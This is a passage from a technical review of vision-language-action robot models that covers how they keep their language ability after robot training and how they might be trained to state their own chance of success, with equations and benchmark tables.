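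The lack of insulation and a final stage without text seem the most likely explanations, because either could directly cause the model to lose its language ability. None of the papers varies one factor at a time while testing both question answering and control. A builder who relies on co-training should at least keep the image questions in the training data through the last round of fine-tuning.

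### Writing actions as ordinary text

Like Yu and colleagues, Hancock and colleagues attribute forgetting to the mismatch between robot data and the VLM's original training data. Their method, VLM2VLA, tries to remove this mismatch by describing movements in words and numbers the VLM already knows. Before any robot training, their backbone, Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, assigned these descriptions much higher probability than the same movements written with rarely used tokens.

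For an instruction $L$ and an image $\bar{o}_i$, the model first writes a subtask $l_i$, such as "move to the lid handle". It then writes a rough motion plan $m_i$, such as "move down and slightly forward", and finally the movement $\bar{a}_i$ as a list of numbers:

$$p(\bar{a}_i, m_i, l_i \mid \bar{o}_i, L) = p(l_i \mid \bar{o}_i, L)\; p(m_i \mid l_i, \bar{o}_i)\; p(\bar{a}_i \mid m_i, l_i, \bar{o}_i)$$

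Each entry in the list has four numbers, three for the change in the gripper's position and one for whether the gripper is open. Google's Gemini 2.5 converted the BridgeV2 dataset's demonstrations into this format at a cost of about $900.

Because the new data resemble ordinary text, Hancock and colleagues could use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which changes the network much less than full fine-tuning does. LoRA keeps each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns only a correction:

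$$W = W_0 + BA$$

$B$ and $A$ are thin matrices with few parameters, so the correction can change the layer's behaviour only along a small number of directions.

To test whether the wording of the actions matters, they trained a second version, VLM2VLA-AT, which differs only in replacing the digits 0 to 9 with the ten least likely tokens in Gemma's vocabulary. The table compares both versions with the original model.

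| Benchmark | Gemma before | VLM2VLA-AT (action tokens) | VLM2VLA (ordinary digits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level questions (MMMU) | 46.0 | 45.9 | 42.7 |
| Text in photographs (TextVQA) | 68.9 | 64.2 | 64.9 |
| Scanned documents (DocVQA) | 80.6 | 74.6 | 78.4 |
| Charts (ChartQA) | 55.1 | 41.8 | 58.3 |
| Diagrams (AI2D) | 78.5 | 74.1 | 74.0 |
| Reading text (OCRBench) | 75.0 | 65.5 | 63.9 |
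| Everyday scenes (RealWorldQA) | 50.6 | 44.5 | 43.3 |

VLM2VLA keeps at least 85% of Gemma's score on each of the paper's twelve benchmarks. The version with action tokens does nearly as well and scores higher than VLM2VLA on five of them, so writing actions as ordinary digits cannot be the main reason the model keeps its language ability. Hancock and colleagues credit LoRA, which is plausible, but they did not test this by fully fine-tuning Gemma on the same data.

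ECoT is a variant of OpenVLA that writes out its reasoning before it moves. Like VLM2VLA, it was trained on BridgeV2 and produces text about the task, but it scored 0 on most of the benchmarks. This is some indirect evidence that training a model to write sentences about robot movements is not enough to keep it able to answer other questions.

On MME, the yes-or-no benchmark, Gemma scored 1,182.3 before robot training and VLM2VLA scored 1,391.7 after it. The increase looks encouraging because this format is the closest to "Will the robot succeed?", but it may not mean that the model became better at judging images. Gemma's score before training was barely above the 1,050 points expected from guessing, and the way the test asked its questions may have kept that score down.

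The choice of digits made a larger difference to the robot's performance. VLM2VLA outperformed the action-token version on all the manipulation tasks, with the widest gap on unfamiliar ones. When told to pick up the item above a picture of the Pokémon character Ash Ketchum, VLM2VLA succeeded in 60% of 30 attempts, compared with 30% for the action-token version. The action-token version could answer questions about images nearly as well, but it was worse at using such knowledge to move. OpenVLA, which had trained on much more robot data, did best on the simple familiar tasks.

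This approach makes VLM2VLA slower and less dexterous. It took a median of 6.1 seconds to generate one round of movements, and it can't rotate the gripper. It also relies on another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to decide after each round whether to retry the current subtask or go on to the next.

*VLA-0* (Goyal, Hadfield and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea of actions as text further. It trains Qwen2.5-VL-3B to write each movement as a string of whole numbers, with no new tokens or layers, and the resulting model completed 94.7% of the LIBERO tasks. However, the model was fully fine-tuned and the reported experiments measure only control, so the unchanged vocabulary is no evidence that it can still answer questions. This format also creates a specific risk that the model, if asked for its chance of success from 0 to 100, may continue with the numbers of a movement. A reply of "47" would count as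 readable even if it stood for a gripper position.

### A frozen model beside a trainable one

TwinBrainVLA keeps two copies of the same VLM. One copy stays frozen, and the other learns from robot data and supplies a flow-matching action expert with its internal states. At each layer, the trainable copy attends to its own states and to those of the frozen copy:

$$K_{\text{joint}} = [\,\text{sg}(K_L)\,;\,K_R\,], \qquad V_{\text{joint}} = [\,\text{sg}(V_L)\,;\,V_R\,]$$

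Here $K$ and $V$ are the attention keys and values, the vectors that determine how much weight each token gets and what information is read from it. $L$ marks the frozen copy, $R$ marks the trainable one, and the semicolon joins two lists end to end. Information flows from the frozen copy to the trainable one but not back, because the frozen copy attends only to itself.

This design avoids the failure that Driess and colleagues found with a frozen backbone, because the trainable copy can learn whatever it needs to control the robot. On SimplerEnv, a set of simulated tasks in scenes absent from the training data, TwinBrainVLA with Qwen3-VL-4B succeeded in 64.5% of 480 attempts. The same model without the frozen copy reached 55.2%. Size alone does not explain the gain, because a single model with 8 billion parameters reached only 56.3%.

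Freezing the first copy also helped. When Yu and colleagues trained it too, success fell to 58.8%, and with the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B it fell from 58.4% to 49.0%. On a real arm, TwinBrainVLA picked up a block of a familiar colour in 28 of 30 attempts and a block of a new colour in 15, while the version without the frozen copy succeeded in 22 and 9. TwinBrainVLA put all the blocks away in only 3 of 30 attempts.

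Yu and colleagues did not test the finished system on questions, but its frozen copy should answer exactly as the original VLM does, because it has the same weights and receives nothing from the trainable copy. The system has to store and run two VLMs. To avoid this, they also trained a single model to imitate the trainable copy's internal states. That model reached 58.4% on SimplerEnv, better than ordinary training but worse than the full system. Anyone who deployed it alone would no longer have the frozen copy to answer questions.

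The frozen copy estimates success no better than the original VLM, which cannot tell a skilled policy from a weak one without their track records.

### Merging the weights afterwards

All of these methods require a decision before or during robot training. Aissi and colleagues start with a finished VLA that has already lost its language and combine its weights with those of the original VLM. For each weight matrix $l$, they compute the difference between the two models, which they call the task vector:

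$$\Delta^{(l)} = \theta^{(l)}_{\text{VLA}} - \theta^{(l)}_{\text{VLM}}$$

The simplest merging methods add the same fraction of $\Delta$ to every weight of the VLM, where 0% leaves the VLM unchanged and 100% gives the VLA. With 30% of the difference between PaliGemma and π0-FAST, the merged model recovered some of its language ability but completed no LIBERO tasks. With 90%, it completed only 5 to 17% of the tasks, and its language was as bad as before merging.

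Aissi and colleagues divide the difference more finely. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, ordered from the largest to the smallest:

$$\Delta^{(l)} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

Each product $u_k v_k^\top$ is one direction in which robot training changed the matrix, and $\sigma_k$ is the size of the change. The method gives each direction its own coefficient $\alpha_k$ between 0 and 1:

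$$\theta^{(l)}_{\text{merged}} = \theta^{(l)}_{\text{VLM}} + \sum_k \alpha_k\, \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

All the original weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only about 380,000 coefficients. It minimises a loss with four parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda_2 D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\alpha \,\|\, \pi_{\text{VLM}}) + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{act}} + \lambda_4 D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\alpha \,\|\, \pi_{\text{VLA}})$$

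$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ measures how well the merged model predicts captions, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}$ measures how well it predicts movements. The other two parts use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, to penalise the merged model for departing from the VLM's words or the VLA's movements. Nobody has to write new labels, because PaliGemma captions 5,000 images from LIBERO and the VLA supplies its own movements for the same images. Training takes about three hours on one Nvidia H100.

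LIBERO success in the table is averaged over three task sets. "One coefficient per matrix" is AdaMerging, an earlier method that Aissi and colleagues trained with the same loss.

| Model | Questions about photographs (VQAv2) | Robot scenes: state of an object | LIBERO tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 53.8 | 44.4 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 8.2 | 8.8 | 91.3 |
| π0.5 merged, one coefficient per matrix | 38.2 | 43.4 | 4.3 |
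| π0.5 merged, one coefficient per direction | 48.7 | 32.3 | 90.2 |
| π0-FAST | 9.9 | 15.5 | 80.0 |
| π0-FAST merged, one coefficient per direction | 28.9 | 29.7 | 71.4 |

With one coefficient per direction, π0.5 regained most of its ability to answer questions about photographs and still completed 88 to 93% of the tasks in each set. With one coefficient per matrix, it regained language but completed only 3 to 6%. The finer division seems necessary because robot training changed each matrix in some ways that matter for movement and in others that mainly damage language, and a single coefficient keeps or discards both. π0-FAST recovered less, probably because it uses the same output layer for words and movements.

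For π0.5, the learned coefficients averaged zero for the 200 largest directions of change from robot training and rose to about 0.8 around the 1,050th. The merged model thus discards the largest changes and uses many small ones to produce its movements. Consistent with this, in a test with fewer directions, success on LIBERO was 0% with the 16 largest, 64% with 256, and above 90% only with 1,024 or more.

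The merged π0.5 completed no tasks when $\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}$ was removed from its loss. When only the penalty for departing from the VLM was removed, its caption score (ROUGE-L) fell from 29.5 to 7.9, while success on LIBERO stayed at 94.1%. Captions alone were therefore not enough to restore the model's language ability, and it also needed the VLM's full probabilities as a guide.

The method has taken little compute so far, but it requires the VLM and the VLA to share an architecture, and all the tests were in simulation. The recovered language ability carried over from LIBERO images to ordinary photographs. Merging reduced task success more on RoboCasa, a harder set of kitchen tasks, where π0.5's success rate fell from 71% to 65% at opening a fridge and from 58% to 49% at setting up a cup.

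### Answers about the robot's own success

None of these papers reports asking a model how likely it is to complete its own task. Aissi and colleagues come closest, with questions about robot scenes, but the answer to a question about an object's state is visible in the image.

Good scores on such questions would not guarantee a good estimate even if the subject were the same, because a benchmark usually counts only the final answer. Suppose the original VLM gives "Yes" a probability of 0.95 and "No" 0.05, and a protected or merged model gives them 0.55 and 0.45. Both answer "Yes" and get the same score, but an operator reading the probabilities would get 95% from the first and 55% from the second. The merging loss does compare full probabilities, but only on captions.

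Merging would have another limit even if it worked perfectly, because its loss trains the merged model to use words as the original VLM does. If this carried over to questions about success, the merged model's estimates would reflect the policy's skill no better than the VLM's do. The more closely a method restores the VLM's answers, the less they can reflect what the policy learned from robot training. Co-training and VLM2VLA do not copy the VLM's answers, but they aren't trained to forecast success correctly either.

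Hancock and colleagues tried to teach their model a related judgement. They added training examples that paired an image from the start of a subtask with a second image from the same demonstration, and the model had to say whether the robot had completed the subtask in between. It could not do this reliably, so VLM2VLA uses Gemini 2.5 Pro instead. The model had kept most of its ability to answer general questions, but this was not enough for it to judge the robot's progress.

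They give no figures for this failure, and the way they built the examples may have contributed to it. An example counted as "completed" only if the second image came from the exact moment when the next subtask began. If the subtask was to grasp the lid of a pot, an image from one step later, with the gripper holding the lid in the air, would count as "not completed". The examples also came from demonstrations, so they would mostly have shown subtasks that were still unfinished or already past, and few that the robot had tried and failed.

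## Training a robot model to judge its own attempts

The demonstrations that Hancock and colleagues used gave their model few failed subtasks to learn from. To forecast its own success, a model needs to learn from its own attempts, including many failures, with each outcome recorded. No published VLA appears to have learned from such data to state its chance of success in words. Several groups have trained VLAs for related purposes, though, and their results are relevant to how one would do this.

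### Why demonstrations only teach "yes"

Suppose a builder attaches the question "Will the robot succeed?" to every demonstration. The demonstrators succeeded, so the correct answer is always "Yes". If the model gives "Yes" a probability of $q$, its loss on each question is $-\log q$, which is zero at $q = 1$. The model can therefore reach the lowest possible loss without using the image.

Adding a few failed demonstrations to the training data does little to teach the model to judge its attempts. If 2% of the demonstrations fail, a model that always answers 98% has an average cross-entropy loss of about 0.10, so perfect predictions would reduce the loss by only that much. If half fail, the best constant answer has a loss of 0.69, and the model gains much more by using what the scene shows. The failures would also be the demonstrator's, and knowing when a person drops a cup helps little in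 predicting when the policy will.

Demonstrations also contain no examples in which the right response is to do nothing, as Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*. Each demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when the task is complete, and some groups also delete the steps in which the robot stands still. They gave six VLA checkpoints an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks, and the robot started moving in all 1,200 episodes. π0.5 went on to complete one of the ten tasks in 94% of its episodes. Two versions of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 also received instructions such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". They moved every time and completed some other task in 61% and 73% of the episodes. Adding the sentence "if no task is given do not move" stopped none of the six checkpoints.

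Hou, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ConflictVLA-Bench*, tested what policies do when an instruction has a false premise. They altered the instructions of LIBERO tasks in 1,413 ways, for example by naming an object missing from the scene or asking for something physically impossible. π0.5 completed the original task in 94.5% of attempts with valid instructions and still completed it in 77.2% with altered ones. For OpenVLA, the figures were 78.7% and 22.5%.

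OpenVLA's movements suggest that its lower figure reflects failed attempts rather than refusals. When it succeeded with the valid instruction but failed with the altered one, the gripper's approach to the original object was on average 69% as large as in the successful attempt. Hou and Wu's group call this pattern "Failed Persistence", meaning that the robot keeps pursuing the invalid goal and fails on the way. Telling the models to check the premises first did not reliably help. It reduced how often π0-FAST completed the original task under false premises by 20.8 percentage points, but it also reduced the model's success with valid instructions by 38.8 points.

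A policy's attempt at a task is therefore no evidence that it will succeed. Anyone who wants the model to warn of likely failure has to train it to do so.

### Recording the policy's own attempts

The builder first runs the policy, with the weights that will control the robot, on a range of tasks and scenes, and records the images, the instruction and whether each attempt succeeded. Robotics groups already collect such labels for other purposes. *Interactive Post-Training for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), for example, describes a method that improves a policy's actions using a reward from the environment, which is 1 if the policy completes the task and 0 otherwise. The same labels could be used to train the policy's answers about how likely it is to succeed.

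The label has to show whether the robot fulfilled the instruction it received. An automatic check for only the original goal would record 77% of π0.5's false-premise attempts as successes, although none could have fulfilled the instruction. A person or a separate video judge can supply the labels instead, but the model will also learn the judge's mistakes.

Each recorded attempt can provide several training questions, one about the first image and others about later moments, all with the final outcome as the answer. In a failed attempt, the answer is "No" even for early moments when the robot was still doing well. These answers are still useful because the model learns from many attempts. If ten attempts pass through nearly the same state, with the gripper just above the tin, and seven succeed, the training data contain seven "Yes" answers and three "No" answers for that state, and the best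 estimate is 70%.

Twenty questions about one attempt share the same outcome, so the builder should put them all in either the training data or the test data. Failed attempts tend to run until the time limit, so they supply more images than attempts that succeed early. Asking the questions at the same fixed times in every attempt prevents long failures from dominating the data.

Collecting enough failures may take the most resources. In Jang and Choi's tests, π0.5 succeeded in 96% of attempts with ordinary instructions. At that rate, collecting 200 failures would take about 5,000 attempts. On a physical robot, some failures could damage the hardware or endanger people. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) suggests starting with attempts that operators have already recorded, along with simulated failures that someone has checked against real observations.

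The builder can also balance the data by keeping every failure and only a fraction $r$ of the successes. This distorts the estimates in a predictable way. If the true chance of success is $p$, the model will learn an answer $q$ with

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = r\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $p = 0.96$ and $r = 1/24$, successes and failures are equally common in the training data, so the model learns to answer 50%. Dividing the odds by $r$ restores the 96%. Without this step, the model's estimates are far too low, although its ranking of attempts is unaffected.

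### The loss for a yes-or-no answer

Let $y = 1$ if the attempt succeeded and $y = 0$ if it failed, and let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to "Yes". The usual loss is cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\bigl[\,y \log q + (1-y)\log(1-q)\,\bigr]$$

If attempts in a given state succeed with probability $p$, the expected loss is $-p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$. Its derivative with respect to $q$ is

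$$-\frac{p}{q} + \frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

which is zero only at $q = p$. A loss with this property is a strictly proper scoring rule, and the Brier score is another. Although every label is a plain "Yes" or "No", the model does best by giving the true probability. Cross-entropy punishes extreme mistakes harder than the Brier score does. An answer of 99% costs 0.01 if the attempt succeeds and 4.6 if it fails.

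In a language model, the loss covers the whole vocabulary. The expected loss is lowest when $P(\text{Yes}) = p$ and $P(\text{No}) = 1 - p$, which leaves no probability for other tokens. Training therefore also moves the total probability on the allowed answers towards 1, so the model answers this question readably even if it has lost most of its other language ability.

Training the model to write "70%" is less direct, because an attempt shows only success or failure, not the correct percentage. The builder could run the policy ten times from the same starting position and use the observed success rate as the target text. The builder could also use reinforcement learning, where the model outputs a probability $c$ and receives a reward of $1 - (c - y)^2$ after the attempt, with $y$ equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure. This reward is one minus the Brier score of a single attempt, so it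 is highest on average when $c$ equals the true chance of success.

These results concern expected loss, so they may not hold for a model trained on a small data set. A network with billions of parameters can memorise the outcomes of a few hundred attempts and answer close to 0 or 1 for each, which will make it overconfident on new attempts. The usual precaution is to set some attempts aside and stop training when the loss on them begins to rise.

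### When training changes the policy

If a policy succeeds 60% of the time when the builder records its attempts and 80% after further fine-tuning, a model trained on the old outcomes will still estimate 60%. This adds 0.04 to its expected Brier score, and an operator relying on the estimate would interrupt the robot more often than necessary. Any method that uses outcomes to improve the policy makes the recorded labels out of date, so the builder has to collect new attempts after each round.

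Training on questions can change the policy if both tasks share weights, because the updates that make "Yes" more likely also alter the internal states from which the network computes its movements. Including image questions in the robot data can help preserve the model's language ability, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy moves as it did before. The labels may therefore be out of date as soon as training ends.

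Freezing the policy avoids both problems. *SEES* (2026) describes a robot system that trains a small prediction head on a VLA's action-token features and keeps all the existing weights fixed, including the action head's. The new head predicts whether each planned movement will complete the current subtask, so that the system can move on to the next. *VLAConf* (2026) also freezes the policy's features and uses recorded outcomes to turn them into a calibrated probability of success. Neither method produces its estimate through language.

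A builder could get the same protection for a spoken answer with a low-rank correction that the robot uses only for questions. The network would compute movements with the original weights $W_0$ and answers with $W_0 + BA$, so the policy would act exactly as it did when the builder recorded its attempts. Each question would need its own pass through the network. None of the studies here tests this arrangement.

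### A verifier that learns from demonstrations

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling VLA Action Self-Verification via VLM Token Probability Bucketing*, do train a VLA's backbone to judge the model's own output, with a method they call TokenPB. Its name might suggest that the buckets are levels of confidence, but they stand for pieces of movement. A fixed procedure based on the FAST tokenizer converts each planned stretch of movement into a string of tokens, and the backbone learns to predict the strings found in the demonstrations:

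$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fm}} + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{bucket}}$$

The first part trains a flow-matching action expert, and the second is the cross-entropy on the demonstrated tokens. When the robot runs, the expert generates 16 candidate movements from different random noise. The backbone scores each candidate $a$ by the average log-probability of its $L$ tokens $c_1, \dots, c_L$, given the current observation $s_t$:

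$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \log \pi_\theta(c_\ell \mid s_t, c_{<\ell})$$

The robot then executes the candidate with the highest score.

Zhao and colleagues correctly note that their loss is strictly proper, but a proper loss trains a model to predict the probability of whatever the labels record. Here the labels are demonstrated movements, so a perfectly trained model would give the probability that a demonstrator would make a given movement in a given situation. Their theoretical argument assumes that movements more common in demonstrations are also more useful for the task.

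The assumption works well for choosing between candidates. The table shows success rates in per cent for the same trained model, with one candidate and with the best of 16. The real-robot figures are averages over four tasks with two arms. "New" means that the instructions and arrangements of objects were not in the training data.

| Model | LIBERO: one | LIBERO: best of 16 | Real robot: one | Real robot: best of 16 | Real robot, new: one | Real robot, new: best of 16 |
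|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B with action expert | 93.9 | 96.8 | 49.5 | 71.4 | 18.3 | 36.3 |
| InternVL3.5-2B with action expert | 94.7 | 97.8 | 58.6 | 76.1 | 18.5 | 36.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.5 | 98.4 | 65.6 | 77.6 | 30.3 | 44.0 |

The movement loss fell faster with the bucket loss than without it, and success was higher at every checkpoint that Zhao and colleagues compared. This is mildly encouraging for adding questions about success to the training. However, the bucket loss also teaches the backbone about movements, so a loss on words might not help the policy in the same way.

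Successful attempts also had higher scores than failed ones in every LIBERO task set, and task sets with higher average scores had higher success rates. Task difficulty may explain part of this. The score can fall for reasons unrelated to risk. If half of the demonstrators lift a mug by the handle and half by the rim, each movement gets about half of the probability, even if both always work. TokenPB needs the score only to rank 16 candidates at one moment, and it executes the best one even when all are bad. A success estimate, however, has to be comparable across moments and scenes.

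### Training action probabilities on outcomes

Godwin's CalVLA does learn from the policy's own successes and failures, but it changes the action probabilities instead of the answer to a question. Its confidence score $c(o)$ for an observation $o$ is the average probability of OpenVLA's seven selected action tokens, the same signal that Zollo and Zemel tested as a proxy for success. Training pairs an observation $o^+$ from a successful attempt with an observation $o^-$ from a failed one, and it minimises

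$$\mathcal{L} = \bigl[\max\bigl(0,\; 0.2 - c(o^+) + c(o^-)\bigr)\bigr]^2$$

If the model's confidence is 0.70 during the successful attempt and 0.65 during the failed one, the gap is 0.05, which is 0.15 short of 0.2, so the loss is $0.15^2 = 0.0225$. The loss is zero once the gap reaches 0.2. Both observations come from the same task and from about the same fraction of the way through their attempts, so the model cannot lower the loss just by learning which tasks are hard.

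Godwin ran OpenVLA on ten long LIBERO tasks from 50 starting positions each, and it succeeded in 243 of the 500 attempts. The training set contained 350 of these attempts, including 188 failures, and yielded 11,378 pairs. Training adjusted only a low-rank correction to the weights. At run time, the risk estimate is the negative of the average confidence so far. The table shows how well this estimate ranked failures after 130 and 260 steps on 100 starting positions that were not in the training data. It also shows results for a linear probe that was trained on the same outcomes and left the policy unchanged.

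| Method | AUROC, step 130 | AUROC, step 260 | Mean AUROC | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original action probabilities | 0.428 | 0.469 | 0.449 | 58% |
| Linear probe, policy unchanged | 0.630 | 0.658 | 0.644 | 58% |
| CalVLA, average of three training runs | 0.700 | 0.778 | 0.739 | 55% |

The original probabilities were no better than chance. Godwin summarized them by using the least confident of the seven tokens. Applying the same summary to the trained model gave 0.733, so the choice of summary does not explain the gain. The advantage over the linear probe is less certain, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.011 to 0.202. On the 50 starting positions that Godwin used to choose settings, the linear probe did better, scoring 0.703 to CalVLA's 0.630. With so few attempts, these results do not establish which method is better.

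The drop in completed tasks is also uncertain. The three training runs completed 58, 54 and 53 of the 100 tasks, and a rate from 100 attempts has a standard error of about five percentage points. However, CalVLA could plausibly cause a drop because it changes the probabilities from which the policy selects its movements. A failed attempt can include many correct movements, and the training can teach the policy to avoid them. If the outcome were instead used to label a question about success, an early "No" would only lower an estimate. CalVLA takes its failed observations only from the last 130 steps, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

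CalVLA's score is not a probability of success either. Its loss sets the same target gap of 0.2 whether the successful attempt had a 90% or a 55% chance at that moment, so the loss is not a proper scoring rule. Godwin claims only better ranking and did not test calibration.

### Learning to refuse or revise

Some training methods let the model respond to trouble in words or with a special token. What it learns depends heavily on its negative examples. Jang and Choi's group fine-tuned a GR00T model on data in which 15% of the instructions were empty, neutral or random strings, and the correct response to these was to stand still. The fine-tuned models completed no tasks in 1,800 episodes with such inputs, although in two of the three training runs the arm often drifted by more than five centimetres. When the instruction named an object missing from the scene, however, the robots never held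 still and completed some other task in 66 to 70% of the episodes. The group concludes that the models learned to recognise non-instructions but not to tell whether a task is possible. A model that learns success estimates from too few kinds of failure could pick up a similar shortcut, such as answering "No" whenever the instruction mentions a drawer.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RationalVLA*, used negative examples that resemble real instructions. They changed "go push the blue block" to "go push the orange block" when there was no orange block, and did the same with shapes, objects and actions. GPT-4o wrote further instructions that were unsafe or irrelevant, bringing the total to 14,253 defective training instructions. RationalVLA consists of a VLM, LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters, and a separate policy that generates movements. The VLM ends its reply with one of two new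 tokens. An "act" token passes a description of the goal to the policy, and a "reject" token stops the movement. The label depends only on whether the instruction fits the scene, so even a perfect "reject" probability would not measure how likely this policy is to fail at a feasible task.

The tests gave the robot one defective instruction and then five ordinary tasks in unfamiliar wording. RationalVLA completed 2.26 tasks in a row on average, compared with 1.30 for a system in which GPT-4o screened the instructions for the same kind of policy. RationalVLA's lead was just as large without the defective instruction (2.48 against 1.42), so most of it seems to come from a better understanding of unfamiliar wording rather than from learning to refuse. Adding the defective instruction lowered RationalVLA's average by 0.22 tasks and the GPT-4o system's by 0.12. Song and colleagues excluded the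 defective instructions from the success rates, so these figures don't show how often each system refused correctly.

*Counterfactual VLA* (Peng, Ding et al., 2025) trains a driving model to criticise its own plan in words. The model first writes a plan for the next 6.4 seconds, such as keeping its speed and staying in its lane. It then writes either "Action:" and generates the path, or "Thinking:" and explains what is wrong with the plan before writing a new one.

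The training examples came from the model's own mistakes. The researchers ran an earlier version of the model on recorded driving scenes and compared its path with the human driver's. They selected scenes where the path was poor but improved when they gave the model the correct plan, which suggests that the plan was at fault. Another VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, then wrote a short explanation of each mistake. The training examples included the flawed plans as context, but the loss excluded them, so the model did not learn to repeat them. Training a robot model on questions about its failed attempts requires the same precaution, with the failed movements excluded from the loss.

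When the model had no information about the route, the average distance between the human driver's path and the best of its six predicted paths fell from 0.841 to 0.765. The share of predicted paths that led to a collision fell from 2.24% to 1.91%. The model wrote a criticism in only 15% of cases, mostly in scenes where its errors were large. When the researchers forced it to criticise every plan, the distance rose to 0.932, worse than with no self-criticism. All the training examples of criticism were about flawed plans, so the model had probably learned that a criticism always ends in a change, even when the plan is good. Training on successful demonstrations has the opposite problem, because the model sees no failures.

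Peng and colleagues also ran the trained model through the same procedure again, which gave them examples of the mistakes it still made. After this second round, the model criticised its plan in 8% of cases, down from 15%, and its average error over all six paths fell from 1.56 to 1.50. Repeating the procedure is a practical way to deal with out-of-date labels, but it requires another round of data.

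The choice between "Action:" and "Thinking:" may be the closest these studies come to a verbal self-assessment. The probability of "Thinking:" reflects how much the plan resembles those that needed correction in the training data. But the researchers did not test it as an estimate of success, and it depends on the share of flawed plans in that data. The tests also compared predicted paths with recorded driving, so they did not measure whether a car completed a journey.

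### The experiment that is missing

Two other methods come close by training a single model both to act and to assess progress. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, 2025), the model learns to imitate demonstrations and to predict how many steps remain. That prediction serves as a reward and a success detector while robots practise. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that generates movements and compares two images to estimate how much closer the second is to completing the task. The table shows what each method's output would mean if training had worked perfectly.

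| Method | What the training labels record | Meaning of a perfect output |
|---|---|---|
| TokenPB | Movements in demonstrations | Probability that a demonstrator would move this way |
| CalVLA | Outcomes of the policy's own attempts | Higher in successful attempts than in failed ones |
| RationalVLA | Whether the instruction fits the scene | The instruction can or cannot be carried out |
| Counterfactual VLA | Distance from a human driver's path | The plan does or does not need changing |
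| SEES | Completion of a subtask | The current subtask is complete |
| VLAConf | Outcomes of attempts | Probability of success, read from internal features |
| Ghasemipour's model | Number of steps remaining | Steps until completion |

VLAConf has the right target but does not use language, and Counterfactual VLA uses language for a different target. The missing experiment is to train a VLA on the outcomes of its own attempts, with cross-entropy on a "Yes" or "No" answer, and then ask it about new attempts.

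OpenVLA on the long LIBERO tasks would be a suitable starting point, because it fails about half the time. The researchers could ask for a success estimate at the first image and at a few fixed times after that, and use the question-only correction so that the policy stays the same. They would need three comparisons on the same attempts. A linear probe trained on the same labels would show whether the language head loses information that the internal states contain. The original VLM, trained on the same questions and outcomes, would show whether the policy's weights add any information beyond the images. Each task's average success rate would be the simplest baseline, since a model could do fairly well just by recognising the task.

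The experiment should also test the model on reworded questions and on questions about other outcomes, such as "Will the robot drop the bowl?" A model that can only answer the question it was trained on is a binary classifier, and a probe would do the same job with less training.

A second version could let training on the questions change the shared weights, to measure how much this harms the policy. This would take far more attempts than Godwin's test. Detecting a drop in success rate from 58% to 55% with 80% power would require about 4,300 attempts with each version of the policy, or fewer if both started from the same positions. Finally, the researchers could fine-tune the policy further without updating its answers, then ask again to see how quickly a learned estimate goes out of date.

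## Comparing stated estimates with signals inside the policy

A VLA's internal states may contain information about its chance of success that its stated estimates leave out. If a probe trained on those states can distinguish attempts that will succeed from those that will fail, and the stated estimates cannot, the problem is in how the policy puts that information into words, and training on outcomes might fix it. If the probe fails too, the internal states may contain little information to report. No published study appears to have compared probes with stated estimates on the same attempts, but several groups have trained probes, and one has compared a robot model's answers with its movements.

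### Confidence in the next movement

The probability of the policy's own action tokens is the only signal that needs no training data. Zollo and Zemel tested their average of these probabilities on OpenVLA, MolmoAct and two other VLAs with action tokens. For OpenVLA, calibration improved sharply between the start of an attempt and about its midpoint, then levelled off or got worse. The gap in average confidence between successful and failed attempts was also widest near the midpoint. It closed towards the end, because a policy can still give its next movement a high probability after an irreversible failure. An operator could not wait for the midpoint to check confidence, because locating it requires the attempt's final length, which is not known in advance.

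Action-token probabilities also seem to rank attempts poorly. *SAFE* (2025), which introduces a failure detector of the same name, tested them as a baseline. On long LIBERO tasks that were new to the detectors, the average token probability had an AUROC of 0.52 for OpenVLA and 0.58 for π0-FAST, where guessing would score 0.5. Godwin's test of OpenVLA's original probabilities gave a similar result. Zollo and Zemel reduced OpenVLA's ECE by up to about 40% by averaging its confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction. But across the models they tested, the Brier score generally improved less than ECE, so the averaging probably did more to correct the level of confidence than to separate successes from failures.

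### Reading success from frozen features

Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, trained linear probes on the internal states of several VLAs and left the policies unchanged. Their data came from 1,400 successful and failed attempts at LIBERO-Goal, one of the benchmark's task sets. For step $t$ of an attempt that lasted $T$ steps, the probe had to predict

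$$v_t = \begin{cases} 0.99^{\,T-1-t} & \text{if the attempt succeeded} \\ 0 & \text{if it failed} \end{cases}$$

The target rises towards 1 as a success approaches and stays at 0 throughout a failure. It depends on the time left as well as the outcome, so it is not a probability of success. At the first step of a 150-step success it is about 0.22, even if the policy never fails from that position.

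The table shows $R^2$, the share of the target's variation that a probe predicts. Each row gives the best result for one source of features. A value of 0 means that the probe does no better than always predicting the average. DINOv2 and CLIP are general-purpose image models with no robot training.

| What the probe reads | $R^2$, familiar tasks | $R^2$, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.76 | 0.55 |
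| π0.5 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| DINOv2 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP | 0.67 | 0.51 |
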